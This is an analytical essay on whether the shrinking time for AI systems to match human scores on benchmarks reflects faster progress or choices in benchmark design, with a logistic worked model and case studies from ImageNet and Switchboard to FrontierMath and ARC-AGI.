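# Does AI reach human scores faster, or are benchmarks built to be reached? How benchmark design affects apparent acceleration

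## The claim that newer benchmarks reach the human level faster

Researchers compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. Many benchmarks also have a human score, and when a system first matches it, journalists often report that AI has reached the human level at a skill such as reading or recognising images. Matching the human score took more than a decade on the oldest well-known benchmarks, but only a year or two on several released in the late 2010s. Since about 2020, researchers and news organisations have charted this shrinking interval, often as a sign that AI progress is speeding up. But the people who build a benchmark decide how hard the items are, whom to test for the human score and what form an answer may take. Shorter intervals could come from better AI or from changes in these decisions, and the charts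 alone are not enough to tell the two apart.

*Towards more meaningful benchmarks for natural language understanding* (Potts, 2021) uses a typical item from SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. The system gets a short passage about American football, which includes the fact that John Elway led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. It then has to name the quarterback who was 38 in that game. The right answer is "John Elway", copied from the passage. SQuAD has more than 100,000 such questions, and a system's score is roughly the share it gets right.

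A benchmark's starting score is the best AI score reported when it comes out. Its human baseline is the score that a group of people got on it, or an estimate of what people would get. Its crossing time is the time from its publication to the first AI score at or above that baseline. The system that sets that score is the frontier model of its day, the best-scoring system available at that date. In Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), the research scientist Adina Williams put the crossing time at about 18 years for MNIST (recognising handwritten digits), about six for ImageNet (sorting photographs into categories), and about one for GLUE (a bundle of language tasks).

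### The Dynabench figure

In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) wrote that models used to need decades to surpass estimates of human performance but now routinely did so within a few years. Their chart of this pattern, which others later reused and extended, follows six benchmarks from about 2000 to 2020. The older ones are MNIST, ImageNet and Switchboard, a collection of recorded conversations to transcribe. The newer ones are GLUE, SQuAD 1.1 and SQuAD 2.0, which adds questions that the passage does not answer.

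To fit such different tests on one axis, the authors rescaled every score. A result X becomes

(X − human) / |start − human|

where "start" is the starting score and "human" the human baseline. Suppose a benchmark starts at 60% and people score 90%. A system at 75% has closed half the gap and lands at −0.5, and one at 93% lands at +0.1. Every line therefore begins at −1 and meets the human level at 0. (For a test that counts errors, where lower is better, one has to turn errors into accuracy first, or the line would begin at +1.)

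After rescaling, a 30-point gap takes up the same height on the chart as a 3-point gap, and the chart no longer shows the raw starting and human scores. The slope of a line therefore gives the share of the original gap that models closed per year, not how much better the models became.

Six benchmarks are also too few to establish a historical trend. The three older ones test the recognition of digits, photographs and speech, and the three newer ones all test written English, so the effect of date cannot be separated from the effect of subject. If models had already passed a 2018 benchmark by early 2021, they had necessarily done so in under about three years, whereas a 1998 benchmark had room for two decades. Recent benchmarks that would take longer could not yet appear on the chart as passed. Kiela and colleagues describe one test that models had not yet passed, Adversarial NLI, which is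 not among the six. The best models could not exceed 50% accuracy on two of its three parts.

Crossing times also depend on who counts them. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022), a paper from an overlapping group, gives "several years" for the same three older benchmarks that were said in 2021 to have taken "decades". Ghosh, in a more recent version on a personal website, gives about 14 years for MNIST and three for ImageNet, where Williams gives 18 and six. Ghosh also gives about four years for MMLU, a broad exam-style test, which is longer than the two years for the older SQuAD. The contrast between MNIST and GLUE holds across these accounts, but crossing times do not consistently fall from one benchmark to the next.

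### The 2023 update and what readers made of it

By 2023 Kiela and three colleagues considered the plot "hopelessly outdated", and they redrew it in *Plotting Progress in AI*, a post on Contextual AI's blog. They kept the old formula and used the best baseline in the paper that introduced each benchmark as its starting score. The additions were mostly tests for language models: SuperGLUE, a successor to GLUE meant to last longer; MMLU; HellaSwag, where the system picks the likely continuation of a scene; GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems; HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks; and BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of tasks on which earlier models had done worse than people.

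Kiela and his colleagues noted two exceptions to the faster pace. The first was that the newer curves were slightly less steep, which they attributed to a change in testing. Researchers used to train a system on a benchmark's own practice items before scoring it. After OpenAI's language model GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers increasingly gave the model only a few worked examples, or none. Reaching the human score is harder under these conditions, so the chart may understate the newer models' progress. The second exception was BIG-Bench Hard, where models still lagged relative to their starting score and the human score. Kiela and his colleagues laid the new curves over the old figure and concluded that the pace from a benchmark's introduction to its solution still differed markedly from earlier times. They based this conclusion on the overlay and reported no statistical test.

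They drew the original figure for another purpose. In the 2021 paper it accompanies the argument that benchmark tasks were poor stand-ins for the abilities researchers cared about, and that unintended patterns in the data made them artificially easy. The paper's remedy was Dynabench, an online platform where people write new items over repeated rounds to try to make current models fail. Potts, a co-author, showed the figure in his lecture under the heading "Benchmarks saturate faster than ever", then spent the next part of the talk on systems that failed. Kiela was blunter in a 2022 feature in the magazine *Science*, excerpted in Slashdot's *Computers ace IQ tests but still make dumb mistakes*. He complained that benchmarks made models look better than humans, while everyone in the field knew the problem was far from solved.

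The authors noted in 2023 that scientists and publications had taken up the figure as a quick way to demonstrate acceleration. *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* (Henshall, 2023), an article for TIME, included a version whose title claimed that the rate at which AI surpasses humans at new tasks is increasing. Henshall bases his argument instead on growth in computing power and data, and on better algorithms. The chart's title also replaces the time AI takes to reach the human level on each benchmark with the number of benchmarks on which it surpasses humans per year. That number rises when researchers publish more benchmarks, even if the time to reach the human level on each one stays the same.

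Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024) presents the update to a wider audience. It includes the original six benchmarks and the six additions, and sets the starting point at −100 instead of −1. Its data run from 1998 to 2023, so they don't cover later models. The editors also replaced the benchmarks' names with the names of abilities, so SQuAD 1.1 became "Reading comprehension" and HellaSwag became "Predictive reasoning".

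The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, includes a similar chart. It shows the best model's score each year as a percentage of the human baseline, so 105% means a score 5% above it. This scale ignores the starting score, so a benchmark on which early models were already close to people starts near 100%. The chapter's opening highlights claim that models saturate tests in months that were meant to last for years. A few pages later, the same chapter says that harder tests often remain useful "for only a few years". Both may be true of different tests, but they imply very different speeds, and the second is close to what Kiela and colleagues wrote in 2021.

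### Human level, saturation and mastery

Part of the confusion comes from treating three events as one. The Dynabench caption uses the term "benchmark saturation", but the zero line in the figure marks the human baseline.

Passing the human baseline means scoring above a single number, while saturation concerns how well a test can still tell models apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) set out to measure saturation in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. The EvalEval Coalition (2026), presenting the study, calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores no longer differ statistically and are close to the highest score attainable in practice. If the scores cluster well below that maximum, the coalition calls it stagnation, which a better model may still end.

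Reaching the human score and saturating a benchmark can each happen without the other. In Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), Vanessa Parli, then the institute's associate director of research programs, described a benchmark of questions about images on which the top model scored 84.3% and people score about 80%. The model had passed the human score but still had plenty of room to improve. On ImageNet, she reported a best accuracy of 91% in 2021 and a gain of only 0.1 percentage points in 2022. A single year with so little gain suggests saturation, but stagnation would produce the same result.

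Reaching the human score on a benchmark doesn't show that a system has mastered the skill being tested. In a 2017 experiment that Potts recounts, Robin Jia and Percy Liang added one irrelevant sentence to the passage for a football question, about a quarterback named Leland Stanford who wore number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV. A system that had answered correctly now replied "Leland Stanford". Scores fell across the 16 systems tested. The best system dropped from 81.1 to 39.4, and the system that ranked seventh on the ordinary test ranked first on the altered one. Those were early systems, but in 2021 Kiela and colleagues still reported models that scored above humans on SQuAD 1.1 and far below them on questions in the same format that annotators had written to fool a model.

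In *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected to a 2024 *Nature* headline announcing that AI beats humans at basic tasks. She argued that a system can outscore people on a benchmark named after an ability without surpassing them at the ability itself. The system may have been trained on the test items or very similar ones. It may also rely on accidental cues, as did one classifier of skin-cancer photographs that looked for rulers, which were more common in pictures of malignant growths. Finally, a score that predicts how well a person will do in real work may not predict how well a machine will. A commentary from the University of Sydney (2026) makes this last point about the bar exam, whose pass mark is based on the assumption that the candidate is human.

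If the scores are sound, a model did reach the baseline in a year, and the short crossing times are real. The reason they are so short is still unclear.

### Rival explanations

The popular charts suggest that models gain more ability per year than they used to. If that is right, the speed-up should also appear on measures whose difficulty was not based on current models, and it should remain when the human score is measured more accurately.

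Another possibility is that models start closer to the human level on newer benchmarks. In the launch post for Dynabench, Williams advised builders against making a test too easy, since it would soon be out of date, and against making it so hard that everyone fails. A builder who follows this advice has a difficulty target, a rule for how hard the test should be and for whom, set a little above what current models can do. Models improving at a steady pace would then pass each new test quickly. But quick success doesn't prove that the builders set a low target. GLUE's builders considered it beyond the methods of their day, yet models outscored people on it in about a year.

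Newer benchmarks may instead have lower human baselines. Kiela and colleagues remarked on the "narrow criteria" behind claims of superhuman scores, and a baseline depends on who took the test and how carefully they worked. If the test-takers were hurried or inexpert, models reach their score sooner, even if the models themselves are no different. Retesting people under better conditions would change the date at which models reached the human level.

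Or the tests may have become narrower, so that a high score requires less of the skill they are named for. Williams mentions a dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another, on which a model could do well while ignoring the first sentence. Williams also mentions a set of questions about pictures where the answer to "how many" was often "2". A system that learns such patterns can quickly reach a high score. The telltale sign is a steep drop in scores when someone rewrites the items without changing the skill they test, as in the Leland Stanford experiment.

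Research effort per benchmark is the hardest of these to assess. The charts plot the best score anyone has reached, so a test that attracts a hundred teams will tend to show a higher best score than one that attracts five, even if the typical system is no better. A larger group working on the same test can also build on more of one another's methods. Some of that effort produces general advances, and some only tunes systems to one popular test. Both affect the crossing time, and separating them would require knowing whether the same models also improved on tests that few people were trying to beat.

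## How design alone can shorten the time to human level: a worked model

To see how much benchmark design could shorten crossing times by itself, assume that AI never speeds up, and work out how long it would take to reach the human score on tests of different designs. Let C be the ability of the frontier model, which grows by the same amount g every year. Let D be the difficulty of a benchmark on the same scale. A model far below D gets almost nothing right, a model far above it gets almost everything right, and a model exactly at D gets half. An S-shaped curve, the logistic function, describes this:

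score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The number a sets how steeply the score climbs as ability passes the difficulty. It is large when the items are about equally hard, because a model that can solve one will soon solve the rest, and small when they range from easy to very hard. Suppose each item follows the curve above with a = 1 and the frontier gains one unit of ability a year. If all the items are equally hard, the score goes from 10% to 90% in 4.4 years. If half are two units easier and half two units harder, the same climb takes 6.8 years.

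### The crossing-time formula

The logit of a score p is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, ln(p/(1 − p)). It is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about 4.6 at 99%. Taking the logit of the score straightens the S-curve into a line, a(C − D), which rises by a × g every year. The crossing time T is therefore the distance from the starting score to the human baseline, in logits, divided by that yearly rise:

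T = [logit(human) − logit(start)] / (a × g)

D drops out because the starting score already reflects how hard the test was for models at the time. A builder who makes the test easier or harder changes T by changing the starting score.

If models start at 10% on a test where people score 95%, the logits of the two scores are −2.20 and 2.94, a gap of 5.14. With g = 1 and a = 1, the frontier closes that gap in about 5.1 years. The table shows the effect of changing one feature of this test at a time.

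| Starting score | Human baseline | a | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 1 | 5.1 years |
| 60% | 95% | 1 | 2.5 years |
| 60% | 87% | 1 | 1.5 years |
| 60% | 87% | 2 | 0.7 years |

If researchers published these four tests in this order, a chart would show models reaching the human level almost seven times faster on the last than on the first, even though AI progress never sped up. Doubling a halves any crossing time, as long as the starting and human scores stay the same, so models would reach the human level on the first test in 2.6 years with a = 2. Lowering the human baseline from 95% to 87% shortens the crossing time by about one year wherever models start. That is a fifth of the crossing time on the first test but two fifths on the second, so the choice of human baseline matters more when models start close to it.

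Under the formula, always aiming tests just above current models keeps crossing times short but doesn't make them fall over the years. If builders always release tests on which the best model scores 60% and people score 87%, with a = 1, models take 1.5 years to reach the human score on every test. For design to produce a downward trend, builders must have gradually started closer to the human score, used lower human baselines or chosen more uniform items.

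The rescaling in the Dynabench figure, which sets the starting score at −1 and the human baseline at 0, exaggerates these differences. After one year, the score on the first test in the table has risen from 10% to 23%, and the score on the third from 60% to 80%. In raw points, the third test's gain is about one and a half times the first's. But the rescaling divides each gain by the gap between the starting score and the human baseline, which is 85 points on the first test and 27 on the third. The first line therefore climbs from −1 to −0.84 and the third from −1 to −0.25, almost five times as far. On a test that starts at 85% with a human baseline of 87%, the frontier would cross the baseline in two months, and the line would be nearly vertical.

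### When models start near zero

A starting score near 0% gives little information about how far a test is beyond the models' ability. The true success rate could be 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%. These rates are less than one percentage point apart, but each tenfold drop adds 2.3 logits, or 2.3 years in the example above. They are also hard to distinguish with a test of ordinary size. On 300 items, a model with a true success rate of 0.1% would get every item wrong about three times out of four, and a model with a rate of 0.01% would do so 97% of the time. The formula gives no crossing time for a score of 0%, because the logit of 0% is minus infinity.

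Such floor effects can make steady progress look like a stall followed by a breakthrough. Suppose models start at 0.01% and gain one logit a year. The score stays below 1% for the first 4.6 years. It takes another 4.6 years to reach 50%, then only 1.4 more to reach 80%.

Guessing raises the floor on multiple-choice tests. With four options per question, it scores 25% on average. A model that scores 30% may know the answers to only about 7% of the questions and guess the rest. If people score 95%, the formula gives a crossing time of 3.8 years from the raw scores and 5.3 years after correcting both scores for guessing.

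### The same arithmetic on ImageNet and Switchboard

ImageNet and Switchboard, two of the older benchmarks in the Dynabench figure, have published scores from early systems through the first claims of human-level performance. The logits below were calculated from those scores; none of the papers reports them.

| | ImageNet | Switchboard |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 2009, with a yearly contest from 2010 | 1990s, with the usual test calls from 2000 |
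| Early machine error | 28.2% (2010) | 43% (1995), 19.3% (2000) |
| Human error | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| First claimed crossing | 4.94% (February 2015) | 5.8% (2016, revised 2017) |
| Logits closed per year | 0.4 to 0.5 | not scored by accuracy |

In the ImageNet contest, a system names up to five of 1,000 categories for each photograph and is marked correct if one of them matches the label. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky and colleagues, 2014) lists the entries by year. Its human error rate of 5.1% comes from one person who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported an error rate of 4.94%, which its authors believed was the first published result to surpass human performance on the contest. The yearly results show how the pace changed (gains are calculated from unrounded figures).

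| Year | Best error | Logit of accuracy | Gain since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | 0.93 | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 1.06 | 0.12 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 1.63 | 0.57 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 2.02 | 0.39 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 2.64 | 0.62 |
| February 2015 | 4.9% | 2.96 | 0.32 |

The gain between 2011 and 2012 was more than four times the previous year's gain. The other entries suggest that this was not because the test got easier. The Xerox research centre that won in 2011 with an error of 25.8% entered again in 2012 and did slightly worse, at 27.1%. A University of Toronto team won in 2012 with a large neural network, while the runner-up, using older methods, had an error of 26.2%. By 2013 most teams had switched to neural networks. The contests of 2012, 2013 and 2014 used the same test images, so a and D did not change, and the best systems gained about half a logit a year.

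The crossing time depends on the chosen start date. Williams gives six years for ImageNet, which would fit a start in 2009, when the paper describing the image collection appeared. Ghosh gives three years, which would fit a start with the 2012 contest. If the organisers had launched the test in 2014, with that year's winning score as the starting point, the same models, improving at the same rate, would have passed the human baseline within about a year, as models did on GLUE. Other benchmarks have the same problem, because work on a task rarely begins when its benchmark is published. SQuAD 2.0 reused the format of SQuAD 1.1, so its crossing time leaves out two years of earlier work on similar questions.

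Word error rate on Switchboard is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. Added words can push the rate above 100%, so logits don't strictly apply, but the rates are still informative on their own. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) traces the best results from 43% in 1995 to 19.3% in 2000 and then to 8.0% for its own system. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reports 5.8%, compared with 5.9% for professional transcribers.

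Between 2000 and 2015 the error rate fell about 6% a year. It then fell from 8.0% to 5.8%, a rate of 17% to 20% a year, depending on whether the 5.8% result is dated to October 2016 or to the revised paper of February 2017. The recordings were the same throughout, so neither more uniform items nor an easier test can explain the faster decline. The systems improved faster, whether through better methods, more training data or more effort on this test.

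The date of the crossing is less certain. In 2015 the IBM team put human error at about 4% and expected machines to match it within a decade. Less than two years later, Microsoft claimed human parity, based on both a better system and a higher estimate of human error. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, measured human error at 5.1% and concluded that their system, at 5.5%, had not yet reached human level. On ImageNet, a second person with less practice had an error rate of 12.0%, which models had already beaten in 2013.

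### Does the apparent acceleration survive?

ImageNet and Switchboard show that progress sped up within individual tests during the 2010s. But both belong to the older half of the Dynabench figure, so they can't explain why models passed the newer language tests so much sooner. That depends on how close the starting scores on those tests were to the human score.

As a rough comparison, a model improving at ImageNet's average pace of 0.45 logits a year would go from about 85% to 90% in one year. If people score 90% on a language test and models start above 85%, models can reach the human score in a year without any acceleration. If they start at 70%, they have to gain 1.35 logits in that year, three times ImageNet's average. GLUE's builders thought their benchmark was beyond the methods of the day, which suggests that they saw a gap of more than five points. Models therefore probably improved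 faster on GLUE than on ImageNet, though I infer this from the builders' expectations and not from the scores.

Even a faster climb in logits would not show that ability grew faster, because the scores determine only the product a × g. If GLUE's items were more alike in difficulty than ImageNet's, scores would climb faster on GLUE even with the same yearly gain in ability. Statisticians can estimate a and D separately when many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, but two starting scores and two human baselines are not enough. SQuAD also gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the right one, and GLUE averages scores from several tasks, so a logit on either may not mean the same as a logit on ImageNet.

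Wrong labels add another uncertainty, which is greatest near the human score because each percentage point there is worth more logits. Going from 95% to 96% adds 0.23 logits, while going from 50% to 51% adds only 0.04. Russakovsky and colleagues judged about 0.3% of the labels they checked to be wrong. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) judged about 12% of the original labels to be wrong in ImageNet's validation set, which is separate from the contest's test set. They also found that a third of the images showed objects from more than one category. The 12% does not carry over directly to the scores above, because the contest allowed five guesses per image and many such errors would not have affected the result. But if wrong labels lowered every human and model score by three percentage points, correcting for them would widen the gap between the 2010 winner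 and the human baseline from 2.0 to about 2.8 logits. Models would then have closed the gap almost 40% faster than the table shows.

Label errors can also understate the performance of some systems more than others. With the new labels, the accuracy of a single guess rose by up to 1.2% for conventional image classifiers and by 5–6% for multimodal language models, which process text and images.

Growing research effort could also account for some of ImageNet's faster gains. The contest attracted 21 teams in total over its first three years, then 24 in 2013 and 36 in 2014, when the best error rate fell from 11.7% to 6.7%. In the model, the same value of g could reflect a field that is learning faster or one in which more people are working on the same test.

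### "Fraction solved" is not a unit of progress

All of this arithmetic treats differences between scores as amounts of progress. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, argues that measuring slopes on benchmark charts, looking for speed-ups or extending the trend reveals little about AI unless the scores have natural units, and that most do not. A typical benchmark is a mix of tasks, scored by the fraction solved. Whoever picks the tasks decides how many lie at each level of difficulty, and so how many points a given improvement adds. A gain of ten points early on may reflect much more or much less improvement than the same gain later. Lizka warns that the post was not carefully vetted and that its author has no real background in benchmarking or statistics, but the argument requires little knowledge of either.

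The post's example is FrontierMath, which originally had 300 difficult mathematics problems. A model that solves half of them is not halfway to automating mathematics. If its score jumps by 20 points, it has solved 60 more problems, which could happen in at least two ways. A new training method may have improved the model's mathematical ability in general, or the model may have acquired a single skill that 60 similar problems all required. Only looking at the problems themselves can show which happened. In the worked model, the second case amounts to a cluster of items at the same difficulty, where a is high and a small gain in ability produces a large gain in score.

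Lizka still accepts benchmarks as a rough way to rank models and to record when they reach a milestone. A crossing date needs only this kind of information. It depends on when a model first scored at least as high as people, so stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change it. But turning a crossing time into a speed also requires knowing how much the model improved, which depends on the scale's units.

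Logits are no more natural a unit than percentage points. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that the logistic curve has a built-in assumption about which steps are equal: it treats a rise from 50% to 73% as the same gain in ability as a rise from 73% to 88%. Other S-shaped curves may fit the scores just as well but treat different steps as equal. Lewis also doubts that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, which comparisons between benchmarks usually assume.

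These objections weaken the figures for ImageNet more than the basic argument about design. In the worked example, the first test lasts 3.44 times as long as the third. With the cumulative normal curve, another common S-shape, the ratio is 3.35. As long as the score rises with ability, models that start closer to the human baseline will cross it sooner, whatever the curve. But how many years sooner depends on the curve, as does any claim that models closed a particular number of logits per year.

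### Telling faster progress from different tests

Design can also hide acceleration. Suppose g doubles from one logit a year to two, and builders respond with a much harder test on which models start at 5% and people score 95%. The crossing time is 2.9 years, about twice the 1.5 years for the earlier test, where models started at 60% and the human baseline was 87%. If builders had instead chosen a test on which models start at 31% and people score 90%, the crossing time would have stayed at 1.5 years, and the chart would have shown no change.

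Something like this may have happened in the 2023 update of the Dynabench figure. The Contextual AI post explains that researchers created much harder benchmarks after models quickly passed GLUE and SuperGLUE. The greater distance from the human score, along with the change in testing conditions, could have flattened the newer curves even if the models were improving at least as fast as before.

Comparisons between benchmarks would be more informative if they held design constant. Suppose two benchmarks were published ten years apart with the same starting score, the same human baseline and a similar spread of item difficulty. If g had not changed, they would have the same crossing time. If models reached the human baseline on the later benchmark in half the time, either g would have doubled or many more people would have worked on that benchmark. One could also plot the crossing times of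 many benchmarks against their starting gaps in logits. With a constant g and similar values of a, old and new benchmarks would fall along one line. If progress had sped up, the newer ones would fall below it.

Researchers could also run old systems on new tests to see how scores rose before a benchmark existed, which would remove the effect of its publication date. Suppose models from 2015, 2017 and 2019 all took a test published in 2020. If their logits rose by the same amount in each two-year interval, and continued to do so after 2020, a short crossing time would reflect the test's late publication. If the steps grew larger, design could not be the cause, since all the models had faced the same items. Floor effects would still be a problem, because very weak systems would all score near zero. The test would also put a model at a disadvantage if its builders had deliberately removed the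 items that model could answer.

Tuning to a popular test is a separate problem, and the IBM team had reason to worry about it in 2017. Of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test, 36 also appeared in the training recordings, and the team noted that its models were very good at memorising speech patterns from training. It therefore tested its systems on four other collections of calls that had been out of use for more than a decade. Successive versions of one model improved on Switchboard and on all four other collections. The error rate fell from 8.0% to 7.2% on Switchboard, and from 12.2% to 10.7% on a collection from 2002.

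## What builders' own records say about how hard they made their tests

One way design could have shortened crossing times is if newer benchmarks started closer to the human score. Most of the papers that introduced the best-known benchmarks give a starting score, which allows a direct check. Many also describe how hard the builders wanted the test to be.

### From GLUE to BIG-Bench Hard

GLUE, built in 2018, combines nine existing language tasks chosen to vary in genre, format and amount of training data. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports that an early system based on the language model ELMo scored 66.5 out of 100 on GLUE, OpenAI's GPT scored 72.8 and Google's BERT scored 80.2. By July 2019 the best system scored 88.4, above the human baseline of 87.1.

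GLUE scores rose from 66.5 to 87.1, or 1.2 logits, in a little over a year, while ImageNet scores rose by an average of 0.45 logits a year. Logits on different tests aren't strictly comparable, but this suggests that models improved faster on GLUE, and that a high starting score can't fully explain how quickly they reached the human score.

Wang and colleagues wrote that tasks for SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, had to be beyond the best systems of the time but solvable by most college-educated English speakers. They asked other researchers for proposals and received about 30. After an initial screening, they tested BERT and a group of people on the remaining candidates and dropped tasks that were too easy for BERT or too hard for people without long training. The final eight tasks included the two hardest from GLUE.

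Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, write that the SuperGLUE team had to exclude the large majority of submitted tasks because BERT already matched or beat a majority vote of crowdworkers on them. The SuperGLUE paper, which Bowman co-wrote, also lists licensing problems and complicated formats among the reasons, but doesn't give the number of tasks excluded for each. By either account, the builders kept only tasks on which BERT did badly. Their strongest version of BERT scored 71.5 and people scored 89.8. Because of this selection, the 18-point gap exaggerates how far BERT was behind people on language tasks in general.

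Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, described SuperGLUE scores as essentially human-level about a year after the benchmark's release. In 2021, Bowman and Dahl considered all eight SuperGLUE tasks effectively saturated. Models started 1.26 logits below people on SuperGLUE and 1.22 logits below them on GLUE, which is close to the ideal comparison of equal starting gaps. There is no sign that models closed the gap faster on SuperGLUE, the later test, than on GLUE.

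BIG-Bench Hard is a subset of the original BIG-bench collection, to which 450 authors contributed 204 tasks, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists the selection rules. The team removed tasks with too few examples, more than three subtasks, no human scores or answers that were hard to grade automatically. They also removed every task on which the best reported model beat the average human rater. Models trailed the average rater on all 23 remaining tasks by construction.

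In the 2023 update of the Dynabench figure, BIG-Bench Hard was the only benchmark on which models still lagged behind humans. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reports that by early 2025 the best models scored above 90% on it and developers had stopped including it in their reports. Some of the reasons it gives concern the test's design. Eight of the 23 tasks had only two possible answers, so guessing earned a high score. Other tasks had shortcuts. In one about naming shapes from drawing commands, three "L" commands always meant a triangle. Most problems also needed only a few steps of reasoning, because their makers had aimed them at the models of the time. This last point is the best direct evidence in these papers that aiming a test at current models can shorten the time it stays useful.

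Kazemi and colleagues also set the difficulty of their replacement benchmark by testing it on current models. They chose two of Google's Gemini models as references and made each task harder until both scored below 70%. Lengthening a task didn't always work. When they gave a model longer true-or-false expressions, it wrote a line of Python to evaluate them and still did well, so the team had to change the problem itself.

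The best general-purpose model initially scored 9.8% on the new test, and the best reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, scored 44.8%. These are harmonic means, which low scores on the weakest tasks pull down sharply. Kazemi and colleagues also give 23.9% and 54.2% for the same models, apparently as ordinary averages. For the general-purpose model, the choice of average changes the starting score by about one logit, which equals a year of progress in the worked model.

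### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) screened out questions that models of the time could answer. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions, with $500,000 in prizes for the best. Before submitting a question, contributors had to test it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and on two more OpenAI models if it had no image. A question with a short exact answer qualified only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still qualify if one model got it right, because that model might have guessed.

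Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed the screen and went on to human review. The published exam has 2,500 questions. Because contributors could revise a question and try again, the number of attempts doesn't show what share of distinct questions the models could answer.

The human reviewers held graduate degrees, but they judged the questions and did not take the exam themselves. Phan and colleagues estimated that each review would take three to five minutes, and did not expect reviewers to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five. The guidelines asked for graduate-level questions in most cases but allowed easier ones if the models couldn't answer them, so the difficulty target was based mainly on how models performed.

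Humanity's Last Exam reports no human score, even though it presents the low model scores as a gap between AI and human experts. Without a human score from elsewhere, nobody can measure how long models take to reach human level on the exam or place it on a chart like Dynabench's. Some of the official answers may also be wrong. In an audit of 200 questions, experts disagreed with the official answer at an estimated rate of 15.4%. If the experts were right in most of those cases, someone who answered every question correctly would score not much above 85%.

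GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the finished exam and o1 scored 8.0%, although both had been used to screen its questions. A model's answers can vary between attempts, so it may correctly answer a question it previously got wrong. OpenAI's o3-mini, which was not used in the screening, scored 13.4% on the questions without images.

### FrontierMath

According to *Thinking Machines* (2025), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, built FrontierMath with more than 70 mathematicians and intended its problems to go well beyond those in competitions. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), by a mathematician who later contributed problems, reports that models scored 2% at the launch in late 2024 and that people involved expected scores to stay below 5% for years. Within months, models scored 10 to 25%. Progress then seems to have slowed for a while. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With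 Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites Epoch's results as of September 2025, when GPT-5 led with 24.83%.

Epoch responded to the early gains with a harder set, Tier 4. Its 50 problems were meant to resemble short research projects that a professional mathematician might work on or hand to an advanced postdoc. Each answer had to be a single exact number, typically a very long one, so that it could be graded. Epoch wrote that some problems might remain "unsolved by AI for decades" (quoted in *AI co-mathematician*, 2026).

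When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. By May 2026, the AI co-mathematician, a system of cooperating AI agents, had solved 23 of 48 problems. Epoch ran that test blind, but the system could use unlimited computation, unlike most earlier entrants. In September 2026, the technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that had defeated every AI.

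That final score is on a corrected version with 43 problems. In June 2026, Epoch published a revision that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some of those errors may not have affected an answer, but a model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the official answer is wrong. Some of the rise could therefore come from the corrections.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to nearly all the original problems and solutions, except a holdout of 50, according to *Thinking Machines*. Epoch and OpenAI said a verbal agreement ruled out training on them.

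### ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI benchmarks consist of puzzles that require little knowledge of the world. In the first two versions, the system is given a few examples of one grid of coloured squares turning into another, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every version is designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

ARC-AGI-1 appeared in 2019 and remained difficult for much longer than the language benchmarks of its time. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) puts scores below 20% until 2024. This conflicts with the organisers' own report, *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), in which the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during that year. The same report notes that basic brute-force search, which tries large numbers of simple programs, could have reached 49% as early as 2020. Progress before 2024 was therefore slow partly because of a lack of effort, and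 scores rose faster in 2024, when a prize competition had drawn more people to the problem.

For ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, the team tested more than 400 people and removed tasks that fewer than two of them had solved. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that, as of May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 53.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. The same model took both tests, so the 50-point drop came entirely from the change of test.

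Benchmark builders also choose the human baseline. Panels of people solved all the ARC-AGI-2 tasks between them, while the average individual scored 60%. A model could therefore pass the average person with 61% but could at best tie with the panel. A table OpenAI published in September 2026 includes a score of 95.0%. By that figure, models passed the average person within about 16 months of scoring 3% but still hadn't matched the panel.

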